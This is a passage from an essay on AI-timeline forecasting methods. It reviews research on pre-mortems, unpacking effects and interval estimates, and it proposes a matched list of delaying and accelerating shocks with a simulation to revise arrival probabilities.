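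Two further experiments in the same project compared the pre-mortem with asking for a worst-case scenario. The number of reasons did not differ significantly between the two methods among 72 people working alone, but the pre-mortem produced more reasons among 82 people given a more complex and unfamiliar plan. Its advantage over asking for a worst-case scenario may therefore depend on the task.

People can also produce a good list and then do little with it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams (68 people) at the start of a year-long project. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent those failures. Excessive complexity was a common worry, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their design. Forecasters could easily do the same, so in the last step of the exercise they connect each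 cause to a number.

EFCOG, an association of contractors, published a review of 39 real pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility. It concluded that the technique was an efficient way to find risks. That again measures how many risks people list, not how well they judge the probabilities.

### Imagined failure compared with imagined success

Two sets of experiments compared the two halves of the exercise. The smaller, *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), showed 53 students an email about a possible security breach at their university, which gave them five days to change their passwords or lose access to the network. The students rated their confidence that this plan would succeed from 0 to 100. Some then assumed that it had failed completely and wrote down why, others assumed that it had succeeded completely and explained that, and a control group did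 an unrelated task. All then rated the plan again.

Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the other two (*p* = 0.024), and only the pre-mortem group differed from the control group. One explanation is that people judging a plan already have its success in mind, so asking them to imagine success adds nothing. But each condition had only about 18 students. An experiment needs about 64 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so this one could have missed a real effect of the promortem. The printed statistics also contain minor errors, which imply 54 students instead of 53.

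Keysor and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or in groups, and found no significant difference in confidence. This is mildly reassuring for forecasters who work alone, but with so few students it is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. In the first study, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs, and in the second, 708 made fantasy football predictions. The third asked 615 people about a health goal of their own, and the pilot asked 85 how many anagrams they would solve. Each study compared three of four conditions: a pre-mortem, a pre-parade, a "preflection" in which people imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, and no exercise. Participants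 first set their prediction or goal, and those given an exercise then imagined an outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Participants could then act to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing the prediction.

People who did a pre-mortem were less confident than people who did a pre-parade. They also blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. The groups did not differ in how much they did to improve their results.

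Gandhi and colleagues describe the lower confidence as reduced overconfidence. The gap between the two groups doesn't show that, because the pre-parade might have raised confidence as much as the pre-mortem lowered it. Confidence here also meant how well people thought they would do, for example on a scale from 0 to 10, not the probability they gave to an event.

Both comparisons are conference posters, so neither has the detail of a full paper. Keysor and colleagues describe theirs as the first step in a series of studies. Gandhi and colleagues also have an entry in the 2022 *Academy of Management Proceedings*, but they do not seem to have published a full article. Gandhi's CV (2025) lists talks and prizes for the work but no publication or working paper, and the Wharton School's *Linnea Gandhi* page still listed neither in August 2026.

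### Early arrival is not the same as success

Whether a late arrival counts as a failure depends on what a participant wants. An AI company whose investors are waiting for a return may see a late arrival as a failure and an early one as a success. But someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous, and that safety research needs more time, may regard arrival in 2027 as the worst outcome on the list. Others have no strong preference. If the effects of a pre-mortem depend on what people want to happen, the same early-arrival prompt could affect these people differently. Groups should therefore ask participants before the exercise which outcome they would prefer, and check whether the answers predict whose forecasts change.

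Another way to apply the results is to treat arrival in 2027 and arrival in 2075 as both being failures of the forecast for the invented forecaster with a median of 2034. The paired exercise then consists of two pre-mortems, and would naturally lead the forecaster to have less confidence in the middle of the distribution and put more weight in both tails.

The finding about blame might then carry over too. A forecaster asked why AI arrived in 2075 may point to an unpredictable war, and one asked why it arrived in 2027 may point to a lucky discovery. Both explanations leave out the possibility that the forecaster extrapolated the wrong trend, which Todd gave as a main reason for his own misses. A simple precaution is to require each list to include at least one mistake in the forecast itself, such as a poor choice of baseline or a misreading of the definition. Nobody has tested whether this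 helps.

### Why imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely

The paired exercise can make an arrival date seem more likely just because people have imagined it, and this could be mistaken for learning. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll found the same pattern when people imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. The participants had learned nothing new about the election or the team. Carroll's explanation was that an outcome people have just pictured comes to mind easily, and they take this ease as a sign that it is likely.

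In the review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) argued that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. They temporarily adopt a frame in which the hypothesis holds, which affects how they see the problem, interpret evidence and decide what to look for next. They do not fully leave this frame when the task is over.

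A forecaster who does only the early-arrival half will therefore tend to give early dates a higher probability, even if they found no good reason to. Someone who imagines only wars and treaties that delay AI will likewise tend to favor late dates. Reading a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* may have a similar effect, since the reader also follows one course of events as if it had happened.

Imagining both arrivals should help, because the second supplies an alternative to the first, much like the opposing reasons that Koriat and colleagues asked for. But the two effects cancel exactly only if they are equally strong, and there is little reason to expect that they are. Most people can picture October 2027 in some detail, with companies and models they already know, but they know almost nothing about 2075. Koehler's account also suggests that order may matter, since the first frame may affect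 how people approach the second.

The exercise can also make a scenario seem less likely, because people who struggle to think of reasons may conclude that few exist. If a leader demands ten causes of an arrival in 2027 and participants can think of only four, they may end up more convinced than before that it can't happen. Asking for three or four good causes is probably safer than setting a high quota.

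These effects make the coherence check important. A forecaster who raises the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from 5% to 9% should be able to say which cause accounts for the extra four percentage points, how likely that cause is, and how likely early arrival would be if it happened. If they can only say that 2027 now feels more realistic, they should stay at 5%.

### Best-case and worst-case scenarios

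A simpler approach is to ask forecasters for a best case and a worst case, but it has a poor record when people predict their own work. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish their theses, including if everything went as badly as it possibly could. On average, the students predicted 48.6 days for this worst case and took 55.5. Forecasters who base their 90th percentile on a worst case could also place it too early.

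Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) tested whether thinking through a pessimistic scenario would make such predictions more realistic. Participants described a pessimistic scenario for a task, either instead of an optimistic one or in addition to it. Their predicted completion times hardly changed, even when they found the pessimistic scenario plausible. People predicting when someone else would finish did take pessimistic scenarios into account.

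Most AI forecasters are closer to the second group because they predict other people's work, so there is reason to hope they will use the scenarios they write. Employees of AI companies are partly predicting their own work, and may be more inclined to write a careful late-arrival story and then ignore it. Forecasters who have staked their reputation on a date, early or late, could have a similar problem.

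Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave people past sales figures and asked them to forecast demand and decide how much to produce. Some also received optimistic and pessimistic scenarios. These people did worse, apparently because they focused on the scenario that matched the latest sales figures and discounted the other, and so gave even more weight to recent ups and downs that were mostly noise. In separate experiments published the same year, Goodwin, Önkal and colleagues reported contrast effects between best-case and worst-case scenarios, meaning that people's estimates for one scenario can depend on whether they have also seen the other.

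Participants in these experiments received ready-made scenarios, whereas the timeline exercise asks people to write their own, and forecasting quarterly sales is very different from forecasting the arrival of AI. But a group that meets in the week of an impressive model release could make the same mistake. Members might write both lists, find the early one more convincing because it fits the news, and move their medians to earlier dates. After a disappointing release, they might do the opposite with the same two lists. A group can check for this by setting the lists aside and repeating the revision a few weeks later, starting from the distribution it first recorded.

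## Collecting delaying and accelerating events in equal detail

When a group imagines AI arriving late and then arriving early, the two sets of explanations are hard to compare. One person might describe a war in a careful paragraph while another writes only "better algorithms". With matched shock lists, participants record delaying and accelerating events on the same form and answer the same questions about each. Any remaining difference between the two sides is more likely to reflect what people believe than how much room they had to write.

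### The form

The group first agrees on a definition of AI and a baseline pace. Each forecaster then works alone on two questions:

- What could happen by the end of 2030 that would make AI arrive later than the baseline implies?
- What could happen by the end of 2030 that would make AI arrive earlier than the baseline implies?

The questions about delaying and accelerating events differ by only one word. Each has four numbered slots and a fifth line for "anything else", and half the group starts with the second question. The form gives no examples, because adding "such as a war" to one question would help people start answering that question only.

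For each event, the forecaster fills in the same six boxes. Here is one entry of each kind, with invented numbers.

| Box on the form | Delaying shock | Accelerating shock |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A blockade of Taiwan stops exports of advanced chips | A new training method reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computing power |
| What the baseline already includes | Ordinary shortages and existing export controls | Ordinary yearly gains in efficiency |
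| Probability by the end of 2030 | 10% | 12% |
| Size if it happens | 36 months later | 18 months earlier |
| The same size as a change of pace | A quarter of the baseline pace for four years | Twice the baseline pace for 18 months |
| Overlap with other events | Makes a recession more likely | Matters less if chips are already plentiful |

An event should be specific enough that two people would later agree on whether it happened. "Geopolitical tension" and "a breakthrough" are both too vague. A forecaster can describe a discovery by its effect. The accelerating entry above, for example, states how much computing power the method saves but not how it works.

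The size is how far arrival would move if the event happened, ignoring how unlikely the event is. Some people find it easier to estimate months and others a change in pace, so the form has room for both. A forecaster can fill in only one, as long as it is the same one for delaying and accelerating events. "Half" and "double" the pace are not equal and opposite when measured in years. If the baseline is eight years away, halving the pace until arrival adds eight years, while doubling it saves only four.

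The overlap box is needed when the forecaster combines the events into a revised distribution, because a blockade, a chip shortage and a recession might all be parts of the same crisis.

Warning people about one-sidedness may not be enough to correct it. In *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts*, Whitehead and Curtis (2022) reviewed work on geologists and other earth scientists and concluded that experts do not correct their own biases and that knowing about a bias does not always reduce it. They recommend steps that force people to stop and do something specific in the middle of a task. A form with a blank side for accelerating events is one such step, although Whitehead and Curtis also say that no existing method reliably reduces bias in experts.

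One experiment is relevant to who should fill in the form. Researchers built an artificial seismic image, so that they knew the right answer, and asked 412 experts to interpret it. Only 21% identified the correct tectonic setting, and the experts' answers tended to match their own specialities. A doctoral student working on salt tectonics saw a body of salt, and someone with more than 15 years' experience of thrust faults saw a thrust fault. A group of policy researchers will probably fill the delaying side with laws and treaties in the same way. The group also needs at least one person who trains models and one who knows how companies make and buy chips, or both sides of the form will be equally detailed but reflect only one profession's worries.

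### Splitting a category raises its probability

The number of lines on each side matters because people give a category more probability when someone divides it into parts. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A hypothesis seems more likely when its specific possibilities are listed, which they call unpacking, and less likely when the alternative is unpacked.

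Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 junior doctors at Stanford. They all read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given the same list plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

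Both groups should give the same total probability to everything other than the first two diagnoses. The group that saw the short version gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while the group that saw the long version gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The extra probability came mostly from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31% to 16%.

A forecaster can easily bias a timeline by accident by listing delaying events in more detail than accelerating ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to "political trouble slows AI down by 2030". A colleague suggests being more precise, so the forecaster writes 8% for a war, 10% for a restrictive law, 7% for new export controls and 6% for a public backlash. These add up to 31%, even though the forecaster has no new information about politics. If "technical progress speeds up" is still a single line, the forecast will move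 later.

Part of that increase can be legitimate. The doctors knew that their patient had only one condition, so their probabilities had to add up to 100%, but a war and a backlash can both happen, and adding their probabilities counts that overlap twice. The forecaster can check by estimating the chance that at least one of the four events occurs and comparing it with the original 20%. If the new estimate is 28%, splitting the category has added eight percentage points, and the forecaster should work out why.

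There are two possible reasons, and they call for different responses. A longer list may remind people of something they had forgotten, in which case the new number is probably better. It may also just draw attention to possibilities they already knew about. Redelmeier and colleagues isolated the second effect by asking 52 doctors at Tel Aviv University about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor judged one of four outcomes:

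| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

These outcomes cover every possibility, so the average estimates should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 164%. Forgetting cannot explain this, because everyone already knows that a patient might live for five years. Each group's average was also higher than the frequency reported in the medical literature.

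This is the closest of the medical examples to an arrival forecast, because it divides the future into periods and asks when something will happen. A forecaster who considers only the chance of arrival between 2031 and 2034 is likely to set it too high, for the same reason as the doctors. Asking for the probability of arrival by a given year divides the future into only two parts, which seems safer. When the researchers asked 149 medical students about the same patient, half estimated his chance of surviving his hospital stay and half his chance of dying, and the averages were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%.

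Describing delaying and accelerating events in equal detail doesn't remove the inflation in their probabilities. The forecaster may overrate all eight events on the form because each is named and the alternatives to it are not. The errors on the two sides will partly cancel in the median but not in the tails, so a group could end up with a distribution wider than its members' real uncertainty. *Support Theory* reports that the excess is smaller when people judge frequencies, so the form might reduce it by asking in how many of 100 possible futures an event happens by the end of 2030.

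Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of specificity. A forecaster who divides "war" into three kinds on the form should therefore look for comparable divisions of "more efficient training". They also found that examples in an introduction can change what people do. They had 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache and decide whether to order a brain scan. When the students read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", 20% ordered one. When the text also named four more serious conditions, 32% did.

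### The "anything else" line

People also tend not to notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people branching diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, and found that they were quite insensitive to missing branches. A forecaster given a list of delays with no accelerations may well think the list is complete.

*Fault Trees* also found that presenting one branch as two separate branches made it seem more important, as support theory would later predict. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. To keep detail equal, a group should therefore worry more about one side having six lines and the other two than about one side having longer sentences.

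People assign too little probability to a catch-all branch, so adding one does not fully make up for branches missing from a fault tree. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) report that when someone removes branches from a tree, people do not move all of those branches' probability to "all other". They tested three explanations: the removed causes might not come to mind, people might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they might doubt what they had been told about the tree. They found that failing to think of the removed causes was a broad problem for estimates of this kind, and that uncertainty about categories added to it.

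People assign too little probability to a catch-all category such as "other events", which probably makes them underestimate accelerating events more than delaying ones. Delays are easier to name, so more of them are listed separately, while undiscovered methods have to be grouped in the catch-all.

Members of a group can check their fifth lines, the probabilities they give to "anything else", by comparing forms. Suppose a forecaster puts 5% on this line for accelerating events, then finds three events on her colleagues' forms that she had not thought of and judges to be 4%, 6% and 5% likely. If the three are unlikely to happen together, her fifth line should have been close to 15% for them alone, and her colleagues will have missed events too. Even after she gives the three events their own slots, she should raise her fifth line above 5%, because she now has evidence that her lists are less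 complete than she believed.

### Asking for too many events

A list with ten slots may catch more events than a list with four, but people who struggle to fill it may decide that little belongs on it, as with a high quota in the early-arrival exercise. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that this ease-of-retrieval effect could make a correction for hindsight bias backfire. Hindsight bias is the feeling after an event that the outcome was predictable all along, and a standard remedy is to think of ways things could have turned out differently. People who had to list ten such ways showed more hindsight bias than people who had to list two, apparently because they found it difficult to list ten and took the difficulty to mean that no other outcome had been very likely.

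The wider effect has held up reasonably well, though it now looks smaller. In a meta-analysis of 263 studies, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) found a medium-sized effect on average when people listed many examples instead of a few. They also found signs of publication bias, which could account for up to a third of the effect, and the feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of it. Few of these studies resemble specialist forecasting, so the size of the effect on AI timelines is unknown.

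The direction of this effect is more worrying than its size. If forecasters run out of accelerating events long before they run out of delaying ones, asking for ten of each would make the imbalance worse, even though the requirement is the same for both.

Splitting a category into more lines raises the total probability people assign to it if they can fill the lines, or if the form supplies the events, but may lower it if they struggle. Nobody can say in advance which effect will be stronger for a particular group, so there is good reason to keep the number of lines small. Four is a compromise, and a group could reasonably choose three or five.

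### Equal attention without equal answers

The form is meant to make forecasters search equally hard for delaying and accelerating events, but the results can still be uneven. A forecaster who lists four delays and two accelerations, and leaves two slots blank, has not done anything wrong. The same is true of a forecaster whose accelerations are all small because their baseline already has AI arriving soon, so no event could bring it forward by much.

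Providing four slots on each side suggests that there are about four important events in each direction, and people who want to be helpful will fill them. Redelmeier and colleagues considered a similar explanation for their results, that being asked about a diagnosis makes doctors think it isn't improbable. They thought this might contribute but could not fully explain the results, partly because the effect was strong among doctors given the heart-attack case, who knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes.

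The instructions should let forecasters leave slots blank on either side if they give a brief reason, such as "Any faster growth in chip supply is already in my baseline." The coordinator should not cut the longer list to the length of the shorter or scale both sides to the same total, because either change would assume that delaying and accelerating shocks balance.

A larger group can measure how much the form affects the answers by randomly assigning half its members broad headings such as "politics" and "technology" on both sides, and the other half the blank slots. If the two halves give similar probabilities for an early arrival, the layout probably has little effect on the answers. A difference of ten points would show roughly how far to trust any one version. The comparison needs a few dozen people to be informative, so most teams are too small to use it.

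### What real surveys have asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and superforecasters is one wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) prints every question from the first three waves, and the questions that request lists all ask for obstacles to AI progress or adoption. In the first wave, panelists wrote down what they saw as AI's main cognitive limitations in 2025 and what experts would name as its main limitations by 2030. The researchers turned the answers into a fixed list of seven for the second wave, including shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. The second wave also asked for the main barriers to adopting AI, which the researchers turned into a list of eight for the third, including restrictive regulations and a shortage of use cases.

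None of the 18 questions in those waves is about what could make AI improve or spread faster than expected. By the end, panelists had seen 15 named obstacles and no named causes of faster progress. If panelists respond as the doctors did in the experiments, this could have made slow progress seem more likely to them.

There are reasons not to overstate the imbalance in the first three waves. The barriers concern adoption, which can lag years behind ability, so they have little direct bearing on when AI will reach a given level. Most of the other questions are neutral, such as what score AI will achieve on a mathematics benchmark. Panelists also explained their forecasts in their own words, and Murphy and colleagues drew on 1.7 million words of these explanations to describe the reasoning behind both fast and slow forecasts. The fourth wave, in late 2025, leaned the other way. Forecasting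 Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that this wave's questions were about one accelerating mechanism, the possibility that AI-driven improvements in AI development lead to an explosion of capabilities. The series as a whole is therefore more balanced than its first three waves, but panelists answer one wave at a time, so the questions they see together can still lean one way.

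In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists considered which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's summary of the wave includes the panel's dates for AGI but not its answers about these factors. It also omits the wording, so readers can't tell from it whether enabling and blocking factors had equal space.

Asking what would "enable or block" AGI by 2040 would not collect matched accelerating and delaying shocks, even if both sides got equal space. Continued growth in computing power would help enable AGI, but it is not an accelerating shock because most forecasters already include it in their baseline. The question also misses any change in timing that doesn't cross the 2040 deadline, however large. A war that delayed arrival from 2032 to 2037 would not block AGI by 2040, and a discovery that brought arrival forward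 from 2070 to 2045 would not enable it by 2040. The question is good for finding out what people think AGI depends on, but much less useful for adjusting a distribution.

The barriers question has a different problem. It asked what percentage of the expert panel would say, by the end of 2030, that each barrier had significantly slowed adoption relative to expectations in 2025. Imagine a panelist who sees a 60% chance that regulation proves to be a serious brake. She expects 90% of the panel to say so if it does, and 10% if it doesn't. Her average is

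0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%.

Someone who is certain that the panel will split 58 to 42 gives the same answer but believes something quite different. The forum user titotal made this objection to another LEAP question in the same format, whose answers the institute had reported as probabilities, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute had revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, before titotal's explanation appeared. A shock list avoids the problem by asking directly for the probability that the event will happen.

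AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers contain an imbalance that favours early dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Those asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This assumption removes wars and collapses from the forecast, but no instruction removes major positive disruptions, such as a lucky breakthrough. The combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 is therefore best read as leaving out the worst delaying shocks, which an unconditional forecast would need to include.

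It is unclear how much difference the instruction made. A second group answered a similar question about the full automation of labour without the instruction, and their forecast reached 50% only in 2116. The 69-year gap shouldn't be attributed to wars and disasters, because the second group also considered occupations instead of tasks, and first went through several specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

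The same survey did ask about acceleration, but the question assumed that high-level machine intelligence already existed, so the acceleration it described couldn't affect the arrival date. Respondents judged an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median respondent gave it about even odds of being right. To inform a timeline, the question would need to ask how much partial automation speeds up the work that remains before arrival.

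Survey questions about resources need pairing too. A survey that asks how much longer AI would take with half the research effort should also ask how much time twice the effort would save. The answers can differ in size. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of effort, an eight-year timeline would grow to 11.3 years with half the effort and shrink to 5.7 with twice the effort. Respondents asked only the first question would consider the 3.3-year delay but might never consider that AI could arrive 2.3 years sooner.

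Grace and colleagues also produced the most direct evidence that the design of a form can change an AI timeline. They gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. The others got fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The fixed periods had also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

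A 17-year difference from the layout of the question is larger than the effect of almost any shock a forecaster would write on either list. A group that records its distribution as probabilities by fixed years before filling in the form should do the same afterwards. If it switches to asking for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, its median could move years earlier even if both lists were blank.

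## Turning the two lists into a revised distribution

Once forecasters have filled in both sides of the form, they turn the events into new probabilities for each year. The quick way is to multiply each event's probability by how much it would delay or speed up arrival, then add up the results, as in the earlier table of three delays and their opposites. This shows which events matter most, but it can get the average wrong, and it doesn't give the probability of arrival by any particular year.

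A shock counts only in futures where AI hasn't arrived yet, since a blockade in 2035 can't delay AI that arrived in 2031. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a three-year halt begins in eight years, and a 40% chance that AI arrives before then. The expected delay is 0.2 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.36 years, rather than the 0.6 years you would get by ignoring the chance that AI arrives first.

A change of pace also shifts the arrival date by more when more work remains, so no single number of months describes its effect. Suppose the pace doubles two years from now. If AI was three years away at the current pace, the last year of work takes six months, and AI arrives six months earlier. If it was 30 years away, the last 28 years of work take 14, and it arrives 14 years earlier. A forecaster who writes "18 months earlier" on the form has therefore answered for one amount of remaining work, probably the one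 in the middle of their distribution.

Shocks can also be correlated, meaning that one makes another more or less likely. A forecaster who adds up the delays from overlapping shocks may count the same lost years twice.

### The steps of a simple simulation

A simulation can handle all of this by assuming that AI arrives once a certain amount of work is done, measured in years of progress at the baseline pace. Ten years of work then take ten years if nothing unusual happens and five if the pace is double throughout.

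1. Turn the baseline arrival distribution into amounts of remaining work. A 25% chance of arrival within four years becomes a 25% chance that four years of work or less remain.
2. Draw one of those amounts at random.
3. Draw which shocks happen, when each one starts, how long it lasts and what it does to the pace.
4. Go forward month by month, adding the work done at that month's pace, and stop when the total reaches the amount drawn in step 2. Ignore any shock that would have come later.
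5. Record the date, repeat the process 10,000 times, and count the share of runs that finish by each year.
6. Repeat with only the delaying shocks and then with only the accelerating ones, reusing the same random draws so that luck doesn't add to the differences.

With 10,000 runs, a probability near 20% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so reporting it to a decimal place is pointless. Forecasters who give some chance to AI never arriving can't calculate an average date, but they can still compare probabilities by year.

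### A worked example

In this invented example, the remaining work is equally likely to take 3, 6, 10, 16 or 30 years at the baseline pace. After year 2 there is a 20% chance of a three-year halt and, independently, a 20% chance that the pace doubles for good. If both happen, the halt comes first.

With two shocks there are four cases. The chance of neither is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, the chance of each one alone is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, and the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

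| Case | Probability | Possible arrivals, in years from now | Mean | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 3, 6, 10, 16, 30 | 13 | 20% | 60% |
| Halt only | 16% | 6, 9, 13, 19, 33 | 16 | 0% | 40% |
| Doubling only | 16% | 2.5, 4, 6, 9, 16 | 7.5 | 40% | 80% |
| Both | 4% | 5.5, 7, 9, 12, 19 | 10.5 | 0% | 60% |

The halt adds three years to every date, because AI never arrives before year 2 in this example. With doubling, the first two years stay the same and the remaining time is halved, so ten years of work take 2 + 8/2 = 6 years.

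Weighting each case by its probability gives the revised forecast:

mean = 0.64 × 13 + 0.16 × 16 + 0.16 × 7.5 + 0.04 × 10.5 = 12.5 years

within 5 years = 0.64 × 20% + 0.16 × 0% + 0.16 × 40% + 0.04 × 0% = 19.2%

within 10 years = 0.64 × 60% + 0.16 × 40% + 0.16 × 80% + 0.04 × 60% = 60%

A forecaster who considered only the halt would have used two cases, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. The next table compares that forecast with the other two.

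| | Baseline | Halt added | Halt and doubling added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13 years | 13.6 years | 12.5 years |
| Within 5 years | 20% | 16% | 19.2% |
| Within 9 years | 40% | 40% | 47.2% |
| Within 10 years | 60% | 56% | 60% |
| Within 20 years | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| Within 30 years | 100% | 96% | 96.8% |

Adding the halt alone lowers both the 5-year and the 10-year probability by four percentage points. Adding the doubling as well restores almost all of that, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the shocks cancel or that the forecaster could have left them both out.

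But the rest of the distribution has changed. The chance of arrival within nine years has risen by about seven points, although the example exaggerates this rise because a fifth of the baseline probability falls in exactly year 10. The chance of arrival within 20 years has risen by four points, since doubling the pace cuts the longest wait almost in half. There is also now a 3.2% chance that AI takes 33 years, which had no chance in the baseline. The 10-year figure stays at 60% only because the doubling moves as much probability inside 10 years as the halt moves beyond it.

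A planner can also use the revised forecast to update on news. If the halt begins, doubling may still follow it, so the chance of arrival within ten years of the original forecast falls to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%. Someone who dropped both shocks would have to work this out during the crisis.

Adding the expected delay to the original mean and subtracting the expected saving gives the right mean here. The halt adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 years. The doubling saves an average of 5.5 years across the five amounts of work, so its expected saving is 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.1 years, and the revised mean is 13 + 0.6 − 1.1 = 12.5 years. This method works here because both shocks come before any possible arrival and the saving is averaged over the whole distribution. Using only the middle amount of ten years would have given a saving of four years and a mean of 12.8.

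The order of the shocks matters too. If the pace doubled after year 2 and the halt came three years later, the two shortest amounts of work would be finished before the halt began. The chance of arrival within five years would rise from 19.2% to 20.8%.

### When one shock makes another more likely

The halt and the doubling might not be independent. A treaty that stops large training runs could also prevent a race that would have doubled the pace, so that the two never happen together. Or a halt could let researchers find better methods, so that doubling always follows it. Keeping each shock at 20% but changing how often they coincide gives these results:

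| | Never together | Independent | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.5 years | 12.5 years | 12.5 years |
| Within 5 years | 20% | 19.2% | 16% |
| Within 10 years | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| More than 30 years | 4% | 3.2% | 0% |

When a halt and a doubling always occur together, they offset each other. This changes only the tails of the distribution, making very early and very late arrivals both less likely.

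The effect of correlation between two delays depends on whether they overlap. Suppose two halts each have a 20% chance of happening, and each would last three years from the end of year 2. Adding their expected delays gives 1.2 years. If a single crisis causes both, they run at the same time and the expected delay is 0.6 years. If they instead run one after the other, the expected delay is 1.2 years whether or not they are correlated, but the chance of losing six years is 20% if they always occur together and 4% if they are independent.

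The easiest way to include this in a simulation is to draw the common cause first. Suppose a major conflict has a 10% chance, and that a blockade and a recession each have a 70% chance if it happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Each then has an overall probability of 11.5%. The chance of both is 5.1%, about four times the 1.3% it would be if the two were independent. Accelerating shocks need the same treatment, because an investment boom could pay for both new chip factories and the experiments that lead to better training methods.

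### Double counting

Since a fitted trend already reflects past shocks, a forecaster should adjust it only for a change in how often shocks happen or how large they are. Suppose shortages and other setbacks delayed AI progress by a total of one year over the last ten. The fitted trend is then nine-tenths of what the pace would have been without them. A forecaster who expects setbacks to continue at the same rate should make no adjustment. Cutting the pace by another tenth would count the setbacks twice and lengthen a ten-year forecast to 10/0.9, or about 11.1 years.

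If the forecaster expects future setbacks to cost two years per decade, progress would fall from nine-tenths of the undisturbed pace to eight-tenths, and ten years of work at the trend pace would take 10 × 9/8 = 11.25 years. Taking a fifth off the trend pace would give 12.5 years, which is too long. The trend already includes one year of setbacks per decade, so only the extra setbacks belong on the list.

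The forecaster can find what is new by asking the same questions about every event on both lists:

- How often did something like this happen in the years behind the trend, and how much did it change the pace?
- How often, and at what size, do I expect it over the years I am forecasting?
- What is the difference between the two?

An adjustment can go in the opposite direction from the past event that prompts it. If the record includes a bad chip shortage that is unlikely to recur, the forecaster should add an acceleration. Likewise, if part of a recent trend came from a jump in spending that companies can't repeat, the forecaster should add a delay.

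The length of the record also matters, because an event with a 5% chance each year has about a 90% chance of being absent from a two-year record. A forecaster who uses the trend since 2024 should therefore usually include rare, large shocks at their full probability. Common shocks, such as a modest improvement in training methods or an ordinary shortage, have probably affected even a short trend.

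The spread of a baseline may also already include shocks. In the worked example, the forecaster gave a 20% chance to 30 years of remaining work. Their reason might concern the work itself, such as the problem being much harder than it looks. But if they had a long war in mind, that branch already includes a halt, and the simulation would add another. In that case, they should shorten the branch and leave the war on the list.

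### Asking for the low and high limits separately

Many forecasters won't build a simulation, and those who do must first choose a baseline distribution by judgment. People usually make such distributions too narrow. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for low and high estimates of quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The ranges were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as needed.

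They also found that the wording of the request matters. Some people gave a single range they were 80% sure contained the answer. Others gave one number they were 90% sure was too low and, separately, another they were 90% sure was too high. Both requests leave a 10% chance on either side, but the single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the separate limits 57%, according to a blog post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern. Soll and Klayman's explanation is that two questions make people search their knowledge twice, once for reasons the answer could be low and once for reasons it could be high.

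For an AI timeline, the two questions would be "By which year is there only a 10% chance that AI has arrived?" and "By which year is there a 90% chance?" The forecaster should use the accelerating list to answer the first and the delaying list to answer the second. Asking for the two limits separately still leaves forecasters substantially overconfident, since ranges that should have contained the true answer 80% of the time contained it 57% of the time.

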